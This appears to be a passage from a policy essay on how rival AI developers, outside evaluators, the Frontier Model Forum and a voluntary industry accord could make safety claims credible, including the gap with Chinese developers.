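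Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal penalties. This makes the claim more credible than the same words in an essay. States face no comparable penalties for false statements to each other. Contracts also make developers' promises to each other more credible. For example, OpenAI could sue if Anthropic kept OpenAI's test data after promising not to.

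Staff also move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so some people at Anthropic know from experience how OpenAI makes decisions, although that knowledge goes out of date, and people who left over a disagreement may remember mostly the bad parts. Employees can push their companies towards an exchange too. The Information reports that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies partly in response to employees' fears.

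Investors may push the other way. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning that news of the six-week delay appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

AI developers compete for the same customers, which makes these methods harder to use. A state loses nothing if its rival's citizens are content with their own government, but OpenAI loses a potential customer to Anthropic whenever someone chooses Claude. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to make the other look careless and to read the other's safety proposals as attempts to slow it down.

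### What outsiders can add

An evaluator that works with every developer can check a claim without passing the evidence to a competitor. Six developers would need fifteen exchanges to cover every pair, but only six relationships with one evaluator. The head of the evaluation group Apollo Research helped arrange the 2025 exercise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a study of how training changes a model's traits, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo has also announced a pilot as a step towards placing evaluators inside OpenAI.

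Evaluators' access is growing, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both their science and their independence. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a reason not to offend that developer. This is a bigger problem when the evaluator reports on one company's records that the other company can't see than when it leads a role reversal, where each company can object to a bad summary of its own views.

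The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can supply common definitions. For example, a technical report from the Forum describes how to test whether a model makes a biological attack easier. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. If two companies both use this method, "our model passed" means roughly the same thing from each. But the Forum is an industry body, so its statements are not independent verification.

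Since September, AI developers have also had a government-backed setting for such meetings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised to accept outside audits and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and does not change competition law, but a few hours at one of those meetings would be enough for a first attempt at role reversal.

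### Developers in China

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that all six signatories are American. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common argument that Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies kept new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

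If that is right, American companies can begin without Chinese developers. But the estimate depends on how much Chinese developers gain from following. Those developers' employees know this best, and they have good reasons to understate it. Inviting them to explain would be awkward while Washington accuses several of their employers of copying American models. An American company that described its safeguards to them might also show them how to get past those safeguards.

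American companies can do some of the checking without Chinese developers' cooperation. Most Chinese models are open, so an American company can download one, run it on any text and calculate its loss. Chinese developers can't do the same with the strongest American models, so they have to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish. An evaluator that both sides trusted could test the American models and report the results, but American companies would first have to decide that they wanted Chinese competitors to know them.
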